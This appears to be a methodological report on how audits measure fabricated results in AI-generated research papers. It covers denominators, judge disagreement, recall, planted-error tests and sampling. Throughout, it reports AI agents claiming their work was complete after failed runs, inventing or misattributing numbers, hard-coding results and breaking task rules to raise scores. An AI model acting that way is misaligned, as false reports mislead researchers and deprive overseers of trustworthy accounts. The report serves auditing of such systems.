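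Five of the 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors, and the system wrote manuscripts only for the seven that did, one for each. All the errors that Beel and colleagues counted were therefore in papers about experiments that had run. Four of the seven manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, including both settings and performance results.

One of these experiments shows why the completion rule should include the planned steps. The system planned to test a form of cross-validation that needs less computation, with the model tested on two, three, four or five parts of the data (folds), but the code used two throughout. The system also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, and the results made the reduced version look better, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. The program ran and produced output, so only a comparison with the plan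 reveals that three of the four settings and the rerun of the standard method are missing.

The evaluation covers only one dataset and one research topic, and current agents are far better programmers. The evaluation is useful here mainly because the evaluators reported the outcome of every idea, including those that failed.

### Which runs belong in the denominator

Suppose a system starts 100 runs, each meant to produce one paper. Sixty runs finish and yield sound papers. The other 40 crash, but 30 of them still yield papers that claim success, while 10 yield no paper. The rate of false success claims is then 30% of all runs, 33% of papers, or 75% of crashed runs.

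| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False success claims among all runs | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| False success claims among papers | 30 ÷ 90 | 33% |
| False success claims among crashed runs | 30 ÷ 40 | 75% |

A reader of the papers needs the 33%, while someone who wants to know how the system handles failure needs the 75%. Because the 75% is a share of failed runs only, it doesn't show how often false claims occur overall. A more reliable system that crashes in four of 100 runs and claims success after three of those crashes also has a rate of 75%, but only 3% of its runs end in a false claim.

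Most published audits can estimate only the rate among papers. FabScore starts from finished papers, so it has no count of the runs before them. In *Into the Unknown*, every assignment led to a submission, so the rate among papers is also the rate among assignments. But an assignment can involve many runs, and the published failure counts do not show how many false statements followed a crash.

Beel and colleagues report the counts needed to calculate all three rates, although for papers with wrong numbers rather than false claims of success. The rates are 33% of ideas (4 of 12), 57% of papers (4 of 7) and 0% of failed experiments (0 of 5).

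A larger estimate of the conditional rate comes from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which summarizes a study of Claude Code with ten models from different developers. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. This figure matches the invented 75% only by coincidence, and the two measure different things. A run can fail a test without crashing, so some agents may have had no sign that anything was wrong.

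Counts based on agents' final messages can also differ from counts based on published papers, because somebody may catch an error before publication. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five instances in which subagents, which carry out parts of a project for a supervising agent, invented or misrepresented results. The supervising agent had instructions to double-check their work and found all five, so none reached the final draft. An audit of the papers would have missed all five cases that an audit of the subagents' reports would have counted.

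### When failed runs leave no trace

Among its crashed runs, the hypothetical system behaved acceptably only in the 10 that produced no paper. If those runs leave no log, an auditor sees 90 runs, including 30 crashes that all led to false claims. The conditional rate rises from 75% to 100%, although the system's behavior hasn't changed. The rate is 30 ÷ (30 + u), where u is the number of crashed runs that produced no paper, so an auditor who doesn't know u cannot calculate it. If u were 90, the rate would be 25%.

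Losing the logs of the other 30 crashes has the opposite effect. The auditor then has 60 papers with supporting output, 30 with none, and no evidence of any crash. Under a rule that requires a contradiction, the fabrication rate could fall to 0%, with 33% of papers unverifiable.

Such gaps are probably common, since most of the systems Ding and colleagues examined do not release seeds or execution traces. Beel and colleagues recommend that AI-generated studies include their execution logs, even for abandoned runs. The simplest safeguard is for the system to record each run and its plan before the run starts, then add the exit status when it ends. If a crash prevents the second entry, the first still shows that the run took place.

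## Who makes the judgement and how much evidence it needs

Two auditors can follow the same written rule and still report different rates, because each has to decide whether the code conflicts with the paper and when to stop looking. Chen and colleagues gave two coding agents FabScore's instructions and the same 30 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 144 fabrications, while Codex, running GPT-5.4, flagged 337.

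### One set of instructions, two coding agents

Six people with experience in AI research checked the flags. Two of them judged each flag separately, then discussed it and agreed on a verdict.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as fabricated | 144 | 337 |
| Flags the experts confirmed | 142 | 270 |
| Confirmed flags with the right type of fabrication | 119 | 249 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |

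False alarms lower precision, which is the share of flags that are right. Claude Code raised two false alarms and Codex raised 67. In 54 of those 67, Codex reported an experiment fabrication where the experts saw insufficient evidence. FabScore's rules forbid a fabrication verdict based only on missing files, so Codex seems to have applied this rule less strictly than the experts did.

Without those 54 flags, Codex's precision would have been 95.4% (270 of 283, calculated from the published counts), but it would still have flagged nearly twice as many claims as Claude Code. The missing-evidence mistakes therefore explain most of the gap in precision but only about a quarter of the gap in the number of flags.

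Both precision figures may be a little high. The experts saw the agent's verdict and explanation next to each claim, and people who read a confident explanation first may agree with it too easily. Flags from a single script also tend to be right or wrong together, so 144 flags are weaker evidence than 144 independent ones.

### Fabrications that the agent missed

Recall is the share of actual fabrications that an auditor finds. Chen and colleagues did not measure it because that would have meant checking every claim, even the ones FabScore passed. The audit averaged 48 claims per paper, so 30 papers would have more than 1,400 claims to check.

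Codex's results suggest that Claude Code missed many fabrications. If both agents judged the same list of claims, the papers contain at least the 270 fabrications that the experts confirmed for Codex. Claude Code found 142, so its recall was at most 53%. If the two agents had flagged entirely different claims, the total would be at least 412, and Claude Code's recall would be at most 34%.

However, Chen and colleagues do not say whether both agents judged the same claims. In FabScore, the coding agent extracts the claims itself, so each agent may have made its own list. The extraction instructions are detailed enough that the lists probably did not differ by a factor of two, but an agent that splits sentences into more claims has more claims it can flag. A fair comparison would give both agents the same fixed list of claims.

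A fixed list would also make it possible to estimate each agent's recall from the overlap between their findings. Suppose 100 of Codex's 270 confirmed fabrications were also among Claude Code's 142. Claude Code would then have found 37% of Codex's confirmed fabrications, which is a rough estimate of its recall. The estimate would probably be too high, because two language models are likely to notice the same easy cases.

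An auditor who knows both precision and recall can correct a published count:

corrected count = flagged claims × precision ÷ recall

If the full FabScore audit had a recall of 53%, the count would rise from 1,479 flagged claims to about 2,770, or from 21.2% to 40% of all claims (calculated from the published figures). This shows how much the published rate depends on the audit's recall, which nobody has measured. It is not a good estimate of the true rate, because the agents may have used different lists and Claude Code flagged about five claims per paper in the validation sample, compared with ten in the full audit.

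Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the main audit because they consider precision critical. Precision is the right priority when a flag may damage someone's reputation, but when estimating how common fabrication is, a missed case distorts the count as much as a false alarm.

### A different judge for Into the Unknown

Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions using Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, compared with six under the official judge. It passed seven submissions that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

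Both judges were consistent when they regraded a submission. GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict on 93–99% of the criteria and Opus 5.5 on 98–100%, although the Opus 5.5 figure comes from only four submissions because it graded the other 26 once. The two judges agreed with each other on 81.2% of verdicts on the integrity criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38. An auditor who runs the same judge four times will learn whether its verdicts are stable, but not whether another competent judge would reach them.

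The judges differ less on individual criteria than the pass counts suggest. On average, Opus 5.5 marked 5.4 percentage points fewer of each submission's integrity criteria as failed. Each submission has about 18 such criteria, so the difference is roughly one criterion per submission (calculated from the published counts). This doubled the number of passes because a single failed criterion fails the whole submission.

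A judge may also favor agents from its own developer. When Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, became the judge, the average failure rate fell from 16.7% to 8.1% for Anthropic's agents and from 27.6% to 23.9% for open-weight agents. This fits such a bias, but the difference between groups is not statistically significant, and the software that ran the judge and its access to files changed along with the model.

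OpenAI's agents had the lowest failure rates under both judges, so their lead does not seem to come only from the official judge being an OpenAI model. It is harder to say whether six or 12 is closer to the truth, because no human experts settled the 438 criteria on which the judges disagreed.

### When a judge's errors cancel out

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested a language model on labelling single numbers. They gave Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage containing the number and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and asked it to choose one of the four labels their human annotators had used. Unlike the annotators, it could not open any other files.

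The model recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones (40%) and none of the six that the annotators had marked "not found". An absent value is easier to notice than one from a neighbouring experiment, which looks like support unless the judge reads the labels closely. The researchers' own checker certified only seven of these 53 unsupported numbers, but it missed about half of the traceable ones.

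Two audits can agree on a rate while disagreeing about which claims are wrong, so an auditor who looked only at the totals might not notice the model's mistakes. The model's total would be fairly close to the annotators', at about 42 unsupported numbers compared with 53 (calculated from the published figures), but it would leave out 19 real errors and include about eight sound numbers.

The model and the checker work better together. In data the researchers had not used for tuning, both accepted the same 52 numbers, and 51 of those were traceable. Among all the numbers the checker left uncertified, the model was right about 80% of the time when it called a number traceable, which is useful for deciding what a person should look at next but not good enough for a final verdict.

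### Paper, code or full records

Even a careful judge cannot find an error if the evidence for it is missing.

| What the judge sees | What it can catch | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Contradictions in the text, impossible values | A consistent set of invented numbers |
| Paper and code | Hard-coded values, mock data, wrong formulas | Numbers copied from the wrong run, undisclosed reruns |
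| Paper, code and full logs | Misattributed numbers, crashed runs, selective reporting | Work done outside the recorded session |

A judge that relies mainly on the paper catches little, as the AI reviewers at Agents4Science show. FabScore flagged 1,027 claims in 38 of the 54 papers from that conference. Chen and colleagues then had a language model check whether the AI reviews had caught them, counting a claim as caught only if a review both mentioned and criticized it. The reviewers had caught 142 of the claims, or 13.8%.

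The reviews caught 51.9% of the data fabrications and 32.5% of the result fabrications, but only 10.2% of the experiment fabrications, which are usually visible only in the code. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 63.3% pointed to a contradiction within the paper, and 4.1% compared the paper with code.

The 13.8% figure only approximates the reviewers' recall, because it uses FabScore's flags as the ground truth and because a reviewer who distrusts a whole table has no reason to list every number in it. The share of papers in which a reviewer raised at least one valid concern would be a fairer measure, and probably higher. Still, a favorable AI review is clearly poor evidence that the experiments took place.

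### Planting known errors

An auditor can measure recall by inserting errors into a paper and counting how many the judge finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that saves a checkpoint of every step so that scientists or separate audit agents can question the work later.

The researchers took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on a star-classification project, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the false claims. They repeated the test with five different sets of altered claims and tested the auditor on reports without research records.

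The auditor scored an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full records and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum).

Half the claims were false, so an auditor that flagged all 50 would have had an F1 score of 0.67. Without the records, the auditor scored 0.268, which means it missed most of the planted errors. Its recall was roughly 15% to 31%, compared with at least 93% when it had the records (calculated from the F1 scores and the number of claims).

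Full records help less if they are badly organized. Queen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Kosmos, another AI scientist system, and on a general coding agent, and the auditor scored lower on both. In one Kosmos report, they raised a data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The correct figure was in a separate file that the main summary pointed to. In the coding agent's report, they removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

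Queen and colleagues also tested people by planting errors in an AI-generated paper and giving eight reviewers an hour each to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and code, and the other four also had the full records and an audit agent to help search them.

| | Paper and code | Full records and audit agent added |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
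| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The test suggests that releasing code is not enough to let a person audit a paper in an hour, but the groups are small and the test does not separate the value of the records from that of the assistant.

The 19 findings in the better-equipped group that matched no planted error may have been correct, because an AI-generated paper can contain real errors that nobody planted. Planting errors therefore measures recall well but precision badly, and someone still has to check the unmatched findings by hand.

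In both tests, the researchers misstated results in a paper or report but left the underlying records intact, so the auditor could catch the misstatement by finding the correct value in the records. This would not work on a hard-coded success rate, because the records would contain the false value too. To measure recall for stand-in results, a tester would have to replace a dataset with random numbers or hard-code a metric, run the altered program, and write the paper from its output.

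A good test would plant several errors of each kind and report recall for each kind. If an auditor finds 18 of 20 hard-coded values, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Two or three planted errors of each kind would be too few to give a useful estimate of recall.

### Rerunning the code in the ScientistOne audit

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five AI scientist systems, including their own. Each system made three attempts at each of five optimization problems from computer systems research, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud regions. All the systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

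The audit consists of four checks:

- Score verification reruns the submitted program on the benchmark's official evaluator and compares the result with the score in the paper.
- The specification check looks for programs that break the rules of the task, for example by hard-coding answers to known test cases.
- Reference verification searches academic databases for every entry in the bibliography.
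- Method–code alignment compares the method section with the program. A paper fails only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke task rules | References that do not exist | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
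| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The scores are out of 12 because Meng and colleagues left out one of the five problems, which removed three papers per system. ScientistOne's perfect result therefore covers 80% of its papers. The score for the omitted problem depends partly on how fast the program runs, so it changes from one computer to another. Leaving those papers out is reasonable, but they belong in the record as "not assessed".

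A reported score can fail to match the rerun without being fabricated. Four of AI Scientist v2's seven failures were misattributed numbers, where the writing model had taken a better score from another stage of the project, such as 25.39 when the submitted program scored 22.79. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed during the rerun because helper files were missing, which leaves their reported scores unsupported.

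A matching score is not enough either. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the rerun average but described an algorithm that the program did not contain.

Meng and colleagues reviewed by hand all the failures that the first three checks flagged, and a sample of the verdicts on method–code alignment. Like Chen and colleagues, they did not measure how many failures the audit missed. They also designed ScientistOne to meet the standard behind these checks, so its lead shows that the design helps it pass them, but not that its papers are free of other errors.

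### How close a rerun has to be

If a result varies at random, an auditor who requires an exact match will reject honest papers. Meng and colleagues therefore ran each evaluator five times and set the tolerance from the spread of the scores:

tolerance = the larger of 1% and 3 × standard deviation ÷ average score

The AutoResearchClaw paper with the missing algorithm reported 3,311, and the reruns averaged 3,214. The 3.0% gap was just outside the tolerance, so the paper failed. If the standard deviation had been 40, the tolerance would have been 3.7%, and the paper would have passed.

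Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. A paper this close to the limit is better described as borderline than as a clear failure, and a few more runs might settle it.

Adaptive tolerance also allows larger misstatements in noisier experiments. If a paper claims a 2% improvement and the tolerance is 3%, its score can pass even if the method improved nothing. In that case, the auditor should also rerun the baseline and test the difference between the two methods.

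FabScore's instructions set no numerical tolerance for reruns, so the coding agent decides what counts as a match. This probably has little effect on FabScore's overall fabrication rate, since only about 21 of its fabrication verdicts rest mainly on a conflict with a rerun. But another agent could decide those cases differently under the same instructions.

A number copied from a saved file is already fixed, so it needs no allowance for random variation, and the rounding rule in the claim-tracing study is enough. ScientistOne's internal checker is much looser. It accepts any number within 5% of the logged value, and it passed 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%). Under that rule, a paper could report 83.9% accuracy when the log shows 80.0%, and a difference of that size can be a machine learning paper's entire contribution.

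### How many votes are enough

For the specification check, Meng and colleagues had a language model judge each program five times and counted a violation only if the model found one in a majority of those judgements. One benchmark problem is to rearrange a table so that a language model can reuse more of the text it has already processed. Programs from three systems raised their scores by moving values into the wrong columns, which the evaluator did not detect.

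AI-Researcher's program counts as a violation. DeepScientist's program received two of five votes and ScientistOne's received one, so neither appears in the results. If one vote had been enough, ScientistOne would have had at least one violation instead of none.

A single vote would also produce more false alarms, so it should prompt a human review but not be enough for a public finding. Auditors who use majority votes should publish the split for every flagged case and have a human expert decide the cases where the judges disagree.

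## How units, denominators and samples change the reported rate

Suppose two auditors read the same 100 papers, each with 50 claims, and agree that 100 of the 5,000 claims are fabricated. One reports the percentage of claims that are fabricated, which is 2%. The other reports the percentage of papers with at least one fabricated claim. That rate is also 2% if all 100 fabricated claims are in two papers, but it is 100% if every paper contains one.

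The first auditor uses a claim-level rate and the second uses a paper-level rate. An auditor can also grade each paper against a list of criteria and fail it if it misses any, as Lee and colleagues do in *Into the Unknown*. This all-criteria rule works like a paper-level rate, with criteria in place of claims.

### From claims to papers

Suppose each claim in a paper is a fabrication with probability p, whatever the other claims are like. One claim is then sound with probability 1 − p, and all n claims are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that the paper contains at least one fabrication is

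1 − (1 − p)^n

If each number in a paper independently has a 2% chance of being fabricated, a paper with 50 numbers has a 64% chance of containing at least one fabrication.

A paper-level rate depends heavily on how many claims each paper makes. If each claim has a 2% chance of being fabricated, a paper with 18 claims has a 30% chance of containing at least one fabrication, and a paper with 90 claims has an 84% chance. Authors who report more results therefore look worse, even if they are just as careful.

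In real papers, the formula usually gives too high a figure because errors cluster. If one script prints made-up scores for a whole table of 40 values, all 40 are fabricated together, so the paper had one chance to go wrong rather than 40. Papers also differ in how carefully their authors worked, which likewise concentrates fabrications in some papers and leaves others with none.

### One failed criterion in Into the Unknown

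Only 20% of the verdicts on integrity criteria that Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted were failures, yet 84% of the submissions failed.

Submissions average about 17.6 integrity criteria. If failures were independent, the formula predicts that 98% of submissions would fail and about three would pass, but 21 passed. Applying the formula to each agent separately, as in this table, removes much of the difference. The expected passes are this report's calculations from the published pass rates.

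| Agent | Criteria passed | Expected to pass all, of 15 | Passed all | Passed at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 10.1 | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 2.5 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 1.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Each of the other six | 54% to 67% | Close to 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed slightly more criteria than Claude Opus 5.5, but more of its submissions passed every criterion, so its failures must be concentrated in fewer papers. Which agent ranks second depends on whether one counts failed criteria or papers, though a difference of two papers out of 15 could easily be chance.

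The last column comes from a second grading that Lee and colleagues publish, in which a submission passes if it meets at least 90% of the 18 criteria, so it can miss only one. The number of failing submissions drops from 114 to 104, or 77% of all submissions. Requiring submissions to meet every criterion therefore explains only a small part of the high failure rate, since most of the failing submissions missed at least two.

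The 20% is a share of criteria, so comparing it with FabScore's 21.2% would require going back to the submissions to convert it into a share of claims.

### FabScore's rates by source

Chen and colleagues publish a claim-level and a paper-level rate for each of their five groups. The other figures in this table were calculated from their counts.

| Group of papers | Claims per paper | Claims fabricated | Papers with a fabrication | Fabricated claims per affected paper |
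|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 45 | 0.4% | 10.0% (3 of 30) | 2 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 90 | 11.7% | 59.3% (16 of 27) | 18 |
| AI Scientist | 42 | 13.9% | 43.3% (13 of 30) | 14 |
| MLR-Agent | 18 | 50.9% | 50.0% (15 of 30) | 18 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 51 | 53.6% | 81.5% (22 of 27) | 34 |

MLR-Agent's fabrication rate is more than four times that of the accepted Agents4Science papers when measured as a share of claims, but slightly lower when measured as a share of papers.

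An affected paper has about 18 fabricated claims, whether it is an accepted Agents4Science paper or an MLR-Agent paper. That is one in five of the claims in the Agents4Science paper, but most or all of the claims in an average MLR-Agent paper, which has only about 18 in total. FabScore detected no fabricated claims in half of the MLR-Agent papers.

If errors are independent, the formula predicts from these claim-level rates that more than 99% of the papers in every group except FARS would have at least one fabrication, as would about 17% of the FARS papers. But 75 of the 144 papers had no detected fabrication, and the other 69 averaged 21 each.

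The length of the accepted papers explains less of their high paper-level rate than it first appears to. A typical accepted paper had 90 claims, compared with 18 for MLR-Agent, but FabScore could not verify or refute most of the accepted papers' claims. It could have found a fabrication in about 28 of the 90, compared with 16 of the 18 for MLR-Agent.

The paper-level ranking is also uncertain, because the difference between 15 of 30 papers in one group and 16 of 27 in the other could easily be due to chance. The claim-level gap is much larger, although it narrows if the unverifiable claims are left out.

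The right unit depends on the purpose. An editor deciding whether a paper needs a correction will care about the paper-level rate, but that rate counts one wrong figure the same as 50 invented ones. The claim-level rate reflects how much of the reported evidence is bad, but an author can lower it by adding a large table of trivial results. It is best to publish both rates, along with the number of claims in each paper. An auditor can also report the share of papers in which more than, say, 10% of claims are fabricated, which is less sensitive to a single error.

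### What counts as a claim

A claim-level rate also depends on how the auditor splits a paper into claims. FabScore's instructions count each table cell as a separate claim but a whole figure as one claim, no matter how many values it shows.

Suppose a paper has 40 genuine accuracies in a table, one genuine figure, and one invented improvement in the text. If each figure counts as one claim, the claim-level rate is 1 in 42, or 2.4%. Presenting the 40 accuracies as a bar chart instead would leave two figures and one number in the text, raising the rate to 1 in 3, or 33%, even though the paper would contain the same fabrication.

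FabScore also skips captions and qualitative statements, and it splits a sentence that reports several results into separate claims. A result that appears in both a table and the text counts once, but one that appears in both a figure and the text can count twice.

Leaving out qualitative statements makes sense, since a program can't rerun a claim like "performs better". But an agent can then make a false claim in words without raising its fabrication rate. The rule on duplicates also makes sense, because otherwise an author could change the rate by repeating a number. The rule would be more consistent if it covered figures too, though the auditor would have to read values off the plots.

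Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude most whole numbers and all values with a single significant digit. Their checker would therefore skip "We improved the F1 score by 2 points", which FabScore gives as an example of a claim. If agents invent round numbers more often than precise ones, this rule will exclude many of the fabrications.

The checker also picks up settings, such as tolerances, that FabScore's agent instructions exclude. Human annotators removed these from the labelled sample, but they remain among the 14,577 numbers in the wider automatic check, so the denominator of each agent's certified share is somewhat too large.

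That check covered about 147 numbers per submission, three times as many as FabScore's 48 claims per paper. The difference comes partly from the papers and partly from the counting rules, and the published counts don't show how much comes from each.

### Pooling or averaging

FabScore's overall rate of 21.2% pools all 6,978 claims, so papers with more claims have more influence. The 27 accepted Agents4Science papers supply 35% of the claims, while the 30 MLR-Agent papers supply under 8%. The same verdicts give an average of 26.1% if each of the five groups counts equally, and 48% if the rate is the share of papers with at least one fabrication (69 of 144).

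Pooling is the right choice for measuring what share of the claims in this collection is fabricated. Equal weights are better for comparing types of system, because the result does not depend on how many claims each system writes. Neither figure describes AI-generated papers in general, because the auditors chose the mix of groups.

The same problem affects the widely quoted figure that over 70% of the Agents4Science submissions contain fabrications. Chen and colleagues took all 27 accepted papers with available code and added an equal number of rejected ones. The 70.4% rate therefore applies to a conference that accepts half its submissions. If only one in five submissions with code had been accepted, the paper-level rate would rise to about 77% and the claim-level rate from 27% to about 41% (calculated from the published rates and claim counts).

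An auditor can help readers correct for an unrepresentative sample by publishing how common each group is. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. The researchers split the papers almost equally between those with code, data and trained models, those without the models, and those without code. The paper also reports that these groups make up 33%, 44% and 13% of all the papers the researchers classified. The strongest agent reproduced 27 of the 100 results, and a reader can use the published shares to calculate a rate of about 30% for a typical mix of such papers.

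### Papers that never enter the sample

FabScore can only audit papers with code, so the fabrication rate among papers without code is unknown. Suppose 60 of 100 papers come with code and 42 of those contain a fabrication. The rate among audited papers is 70%, but the rate among all 100 could be from 42% to 82%.

The audited rate may be too low, because authors who release code may be more careful and authors who invented an experiment have a reason to withhold their code. But some automated systems publish everything by default, so for them releasing code is little evidence of the quality of the work. The size and direction of the bias probably differ between sources.

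Papers can also drop out of the sample because they are hard to process. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on all 135 *Into the Unknown* submissions but obtained results for 99. Of the other 36, 16 exceeded a storage limit, 15 ran out of time, three contained no claims and two failed.

Of the 36 missing submissions, 26 came from the three agents that had passed the integrity check on at least one paper, so the losses were far from random. GPT-6 Astra, whose numbers were the easiest to trace, has only four submissions left. The checker certified an average of 18% of the numbers in each of the 99 submissions, but the average rises to 25% if every agent counts equally (both calculated from the published figures for each agent). The 18% figure alone probably makes the agents' numbers look harder to trace than they are.

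### Small samples and clustered claims

The 80% from *MLR-Bench* is eight tasks out of ten, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. If the true rate were 44%, the chance of seeing eight or more would be only 2.5%, and if it were 97%, the chance of seeing eight or fewer would be similar. Any true rate between those limits is reasonably compatible with the result.

Even this wide interval assumes a random sample of tasks. Chen and colleagues picked theirs by hand, so the interval doesn't cover the possibility that these tasks were unusually easy or hard.

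FabScore's paper-level rates have wide intervals too.

| Group | Papers with a fabrication | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FARS | 3 of 30 | 2% to 27% |
| AI Scientist | 13 of 30 | 25% to 63% |
| MLR-Agent | 15 of 30 | 31% to 69% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 16 of 27 | 39% to 78% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 22 of 27 | 62% to 94% |

FARS has a clearly lower rate than either Agents4Science group, but the intervals for the three middle groups overlap heavily. The accepted group includes every accepted paper with code, so its interval matters only for drawing conclusions about similar papers elsewhere.

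Claim-level rates are less precise than the large number of claims makes them seem. The 0.4% rate for FARS comes from about five fabricated claims in three papers. If one more paper of average length had been entirely fabricated, the rate would have been 3.7%.

A rough correction for clustering is to divide the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of claims per paper and r measures how similar the verdicts within a paper are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). FabScore has about 48 claims per paper. If r were 0.5, an assumed value, the divisor would be 24.5, and the 6,978 claims would carry about as much information as 285 independent ones. The margin of error on the 21.2% would be about five percentage points rather than one.

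An auditor who has the individual verdicts can use a cluster bootstrap instead of guessing r. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this to calculate intervals for their checker. They drew whole submissions at random, with replacement, recalculated the result, and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. Drawing whole submissions keeps the claims in each paper together, but the method becomes unreliable when there are only a few papers, and their held-out sample had eight.

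Grading the same paper repeatedly makes its verdict more stable but doesn't make the sample of papers larger. In *Into the Unknown*, 450 of the judge's 540 gradings (83%) ended in an integrity failure, but the judge graded each of 135 submissions four times, and those submissions came from only nine agents and 15 research problems.

### The 59% figure

Another rate uses the review as its unit. According to Salunkhe and colleagues' summary of *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of ten AI-generated manuscripts.

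Researchers turned eight award-winning papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference into research assignments and gave each one to six AI scientist systems. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight of the 45 manuscripts were too short. AI reviewers accepted ten of the remaining 37. Each of the ten went to three human reviewers, who scored it and judged, yes or no, whether it contained hallucinations.

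Gaddipati and colleagues describe the 59% as a share of "accepted automated reviews" in the abstract, but as a share of all the human evaluations in the results. It can't be a share of the ten papers or of thirty reviews, because no whole number out of ten or thirty rounds to 59%. However, 17 out of 29 does, so perhaps one review was missing.

The share of papers with a reported problem could be quite different from the share of reviews that report one. If ten papers each receive three reviews, and 18 of the 30 reviews report a problem, the paper-level rate depends on how those reports are distributed and how many are needed to count a paper. If one report is enough, the rate could be anything from 60%, with all 18 reports on six papers, to 100%, with at least one report on every paper. If all three reviewers have to report a problem, the rate could be anything from 0%, with two reports on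 each of nine papers, to 60%, with all 18 reports on six papers.

The figure could overstate or understate fabrication. The reviewers knew that AI systems had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious, and "unsupported" can also include a weak argument. But Salunkhe and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not validate the experiments behind the manuscripts, so a consistent set of invented numbers could go unnoticed.

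One result suggests that reviewers did miss fabrications. CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers must be invented. Yet only 33% of the reviews of its papers reported a fabricated or unsupported claim. Some of the assignments were theoretical or position papers, so its papers may have contained few experimental results. If not, the reviewers missed most of the fabrications.

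The rates for individual systems are based on very little data. AI Researcher's 100% comes from a single paper, and only ten papers reached the human reviewers. All ten had passed an AI review, so the 59% does not apply to the 35 manuscripts that did not pass.

### The published rates side by side

The table lists the best-known rates with the choices behind each one. It leaves out rates that apply only to failed runs, which have a different denominator. The rate from Meng and colleagues is the highest failure rate in their rerun check, where two of the five systems tied for it.

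| Source and rate | Unit | Evidence | Missing evidence | Judge | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, FabScore: 21.2% | Claims | Paper and code, with reruns | Not counted as fabricated, but stays in the denominator | Claude Code, with human checks of its flags in 30 papers | 6,978 claims from 144 papers with code |
| FabScore, FARS papers: 0.4% | Claims | Same | Same | Same | 1,352 claims from 30 papers |
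| FabScore, Agents4Science: 70.4% | Papers with at least one fabrication | Same | Same | Same | 27 accepted and 27 rejected papers |
| FabScore, rejected Agents4Science papers: 81.5% | Papers with at least one fabrication | Same | Same | Same | 27 papers |
| Chen and colleagues, *MLR-Bench*: 80% | Tasks | Agent's output and execution log | No separate category | Two language models | 10 tasks picked by hand |
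| Lee and colleagues, *Into the Unknown*: 84% | Submissions that miss any integrity criterion | Paper, code and logs | Counts against the submission | GPT-6 Astra, four gradings each | 135 submissions from nine agents |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues: 81% | Unsupported numbers that have a wrong source, weighted | Paper and result files | "Not found", which is not a finding of fabrication | Human annotators | 53 unsupported numbers among 256 labelled |
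| Gaddipati and colleagues: 59% | Human reviews | Manuscript | Unsupported and fabricated claims counted together | Three human reviewers per paper | 10 papers that AI reviewers had accepted |
| Meng and colleagues: 58% | Papers whose score fails a rerun | Paper, program and official evaluator | A crash during the rerun counts as a failure | Automatic rerun, with failures checked by hand | 12 papers per system |
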